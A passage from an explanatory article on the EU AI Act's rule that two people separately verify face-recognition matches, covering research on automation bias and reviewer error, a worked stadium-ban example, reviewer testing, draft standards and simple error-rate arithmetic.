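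*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested a task closer to the one in Article 14(5). Commercial software searched real passport photographs and returned a list of candidates, and people decided whether any candidate was the right person. Untrained participants were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day were no better. The task is probably harder than an ordinary comparison because the software selects the faces that look most alike.

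Specialists called facial examiners reliably outperform untrained people, according to Hua and colleagues, and many of the best algorithms perform about as well as experts. A company that has ordinary staff confirm matches may therefore be asking them to check a system that is better at it than they are.

### The effect of seeing an answer first

The Act requires suppliers to help reviewers "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Hua and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a fictitious algorithm labelled 60% of face pairs correctly and 20% wrongly, and left the rest unresolved. Participants followed the labels even when told to ignore them.

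In the paper's own experiment, 129 members of the public judged 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated system's answer and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

The system's help made people more accurate on average, especially when they had only two seconds to look. But they were still less accurate than the system alone. On the pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw its answer, so some people must have abandoned a correct judgement.

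Unlike these participants, real reviewers could look at the pictures again. An earlier version of the experiment with an easier test showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant. Even so, the result suggests that asking reviewers to decide before they see the system's answer gives little protection if they can change their decision afterwards.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) had 376 volunteers rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a decision attributed to a person or a computer. The decision influenced their ratings, and the attribution made no difference. Hiding the system's score from the second reviewer would therefore do little to make the second review independent if that reviewer could still see the first one's verdict.

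People also seem to rely more on the system when the faces are harder to compare. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found this for masked faces. The same may be true of blurred images from security cameras.

Hospital evidence supports the same conclusion. Westbrook and colleagues found that primed double-checks did not significantly reduce nurses' errors. They observed very few fully independent checks, so their study is much weaker evidence about how well those work.

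### One match under a weak and a strong procedure

Suppose someone throws a flare at a football match. The club's system compares a face from the security cameras with a database of past offenders and matches it to Person A, who was at home.

Under a weak procedure, the operator sees A's name, the word "match" and a high score, glances at the two pictures and confirms the match. The operator then asks a junior colleague, "It's A, can you confirm?" The colleague can see the first confirmation and adds another. The log contains two confirmations, 20 seconds apart, and the club bans A.

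A strong procedure could work like this:

1. The software removes the name and score and puts the pair of pictures in a queue with other pairs, including some known lookalikes. Reviewers can no longer assume that the system thinks every pair is a match.
2. The first reviewer answers "same", "different" or "cannot tell", and the software locks the answer.
3. A second reviewer, who reports to a different manager, judges the pair without seeing the first answer.
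4. If both answer "same", somebody checks the match against other evidence, such as whether A had a ticket.
5. If the reviewers disagree or the other evidence contradicts the match, the club does not act on it.

The fourth step is useful because two careful reviewers can both mistake A for a close lookalike. A ticket record is a different kind of evidence, so it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The ticket record comes after the face comparison so that it does not influence how the reviewers judge the faces.

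The Act does not specify what happens when reviewers disagree. A club might bring in a third person and act if two of the three confirm the match, which seems to satisfy the words "at least two". If each reviewer independently accepts 14% of wrong matches, two reviewers will both accept 2.0% of them (0.14²). Adding a tie-breaker raises this to 5.3%:

0.14² + (2 × 0.14 × 0.86) × 0.14 ≈ 0.053

The tie-breaker would also recover some correct matches that one reviewer had wrongly rejected. But if the club could keep asking more reviewers until any two confirmed a match, requiring a second confirmation would do very little to prevent false matches.

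### Qualifying the reviewers

The Act requires competence and training but sets no test or pass mark. Since experience is a poor guide to ability, an employer should select reviewers by testing them on the task itself, with pictures like the ones they will see at work. *Individual differences in the detection, matching and memory of faces* found little value in testing how well people can detect that a face is present.

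The test needs both matching and non-matching pairs, because otherwise a candidate could pass by always answering "different". It also has to be fairly long. If a candidate correctly rejects 20 out of 20 non-matching pairs, we can be 95% confident only that they wrongly accept fewer than about 14% of such pairs, which is no better than the passport officers' average. Rejecting 60 out of 60 would lower that bound to about 5%.

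The Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its reviewers notice. Organisations would use this mode before the system goes live and again in training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real error.

That objection is strong for one of the agency's own examples, a system that proposes insulin doses. It is weaker for face matching, where the planted pictures can show volunteers and the software can block any action based on them. Planting cases in live work also has an advantage over an announced test, because reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

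An employer can test a person without understanding how they reach an answer, much as a developer can test a TQL-5 tool. But a tool stays the same until somebody changes it, while people get tired, and Hua and colleagues note that human performance declines with time on the task and lack of sleep. It is therefore sensible to retest people regularly and to limit how many matches each person reviews in a shift. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), also recommends manageable caseloads, along with training and independence.

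Reviewers should also retake the test when the system changes. A better algorithm makes fewer false matches, but the remaining ones will tend to involve closer lookalikes, so an old test result may overstate how many of them a reviewer would catch.

### Guidance and draft standards

Official guidance has not yet settled what "separately" means. AESIA's guide tells organisations to have a procedure for separate verification by two people but does not say what information either person may see. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, paraphrases "separately" as "independently", which is stricter but not legally binding.

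A draft European standard may be more specific. Its contents list, given in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes clauses on preventing the release of unreviewed identifications, reviewers' independence and competence, and tests for automation bias. DIN says the public consultation closed on 7 October 2026. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

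The European Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Article 14. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems count as high-risk. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

### Is a second person worth having?

A person and an algorithm working together could in theory do better than either alone, if the person corrected the system's errors and otherwise deferred to it. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* notes that the few studies of such teams have found performance "far from ideal". But those studies measured overall accuracy, whereas reviewers under Article 14(5) can only block a match that the system proposes, not create a new one. Even a mediocre reviewer therefore cannot increase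 the number of innocent people the club acts against, and may reduce it.

More offenders escape when two people must confirm a match. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct matches, the rule blocks 19% of them. For a stadium ban, that is probably acceptable.

A second person also makes it harder for one employee to misuse the system, and the log names two people who can be asked to explain a mistake. But sharing responsibility may make each of them less careful. The first reviewer may expect the second to catch any error, while the second assumes the first has looked properly. The hospital results are consistent with this, although simple priming could also explain them.

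The following figures show how much the procedure matters. They assume that an ordinary reviewer accepts 14% of wrong matches, as the passport officers did.

| Who checks | Wrong matches confirmed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One ordinary reviewer | 140 |
| Two, if the second always follows the first | 140 |
| Two working separately, with an error correlation of 0.4 | 68 |
| Two working separately, with independent errors | 20 |
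| One reviewer selected for a 5% false acceptance rate | 50 |

The correlation of 0.4 is illustrative, but reviewers' errors are likely to be correlated to some degree because some lookalikes would fool almost anyone. On these figures, one well-chosen reviewer does better than two ordinary ones with correlated errors, but the Act would not allow an organisation to rely on that one person.

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second and planting test cases with known answers could reduce the dilution of responsibility. The second reviewer could not rely on the first one's answer, and the employer could score each person separately on the planted cases, so a colleague's answer would not conceal a careless one.
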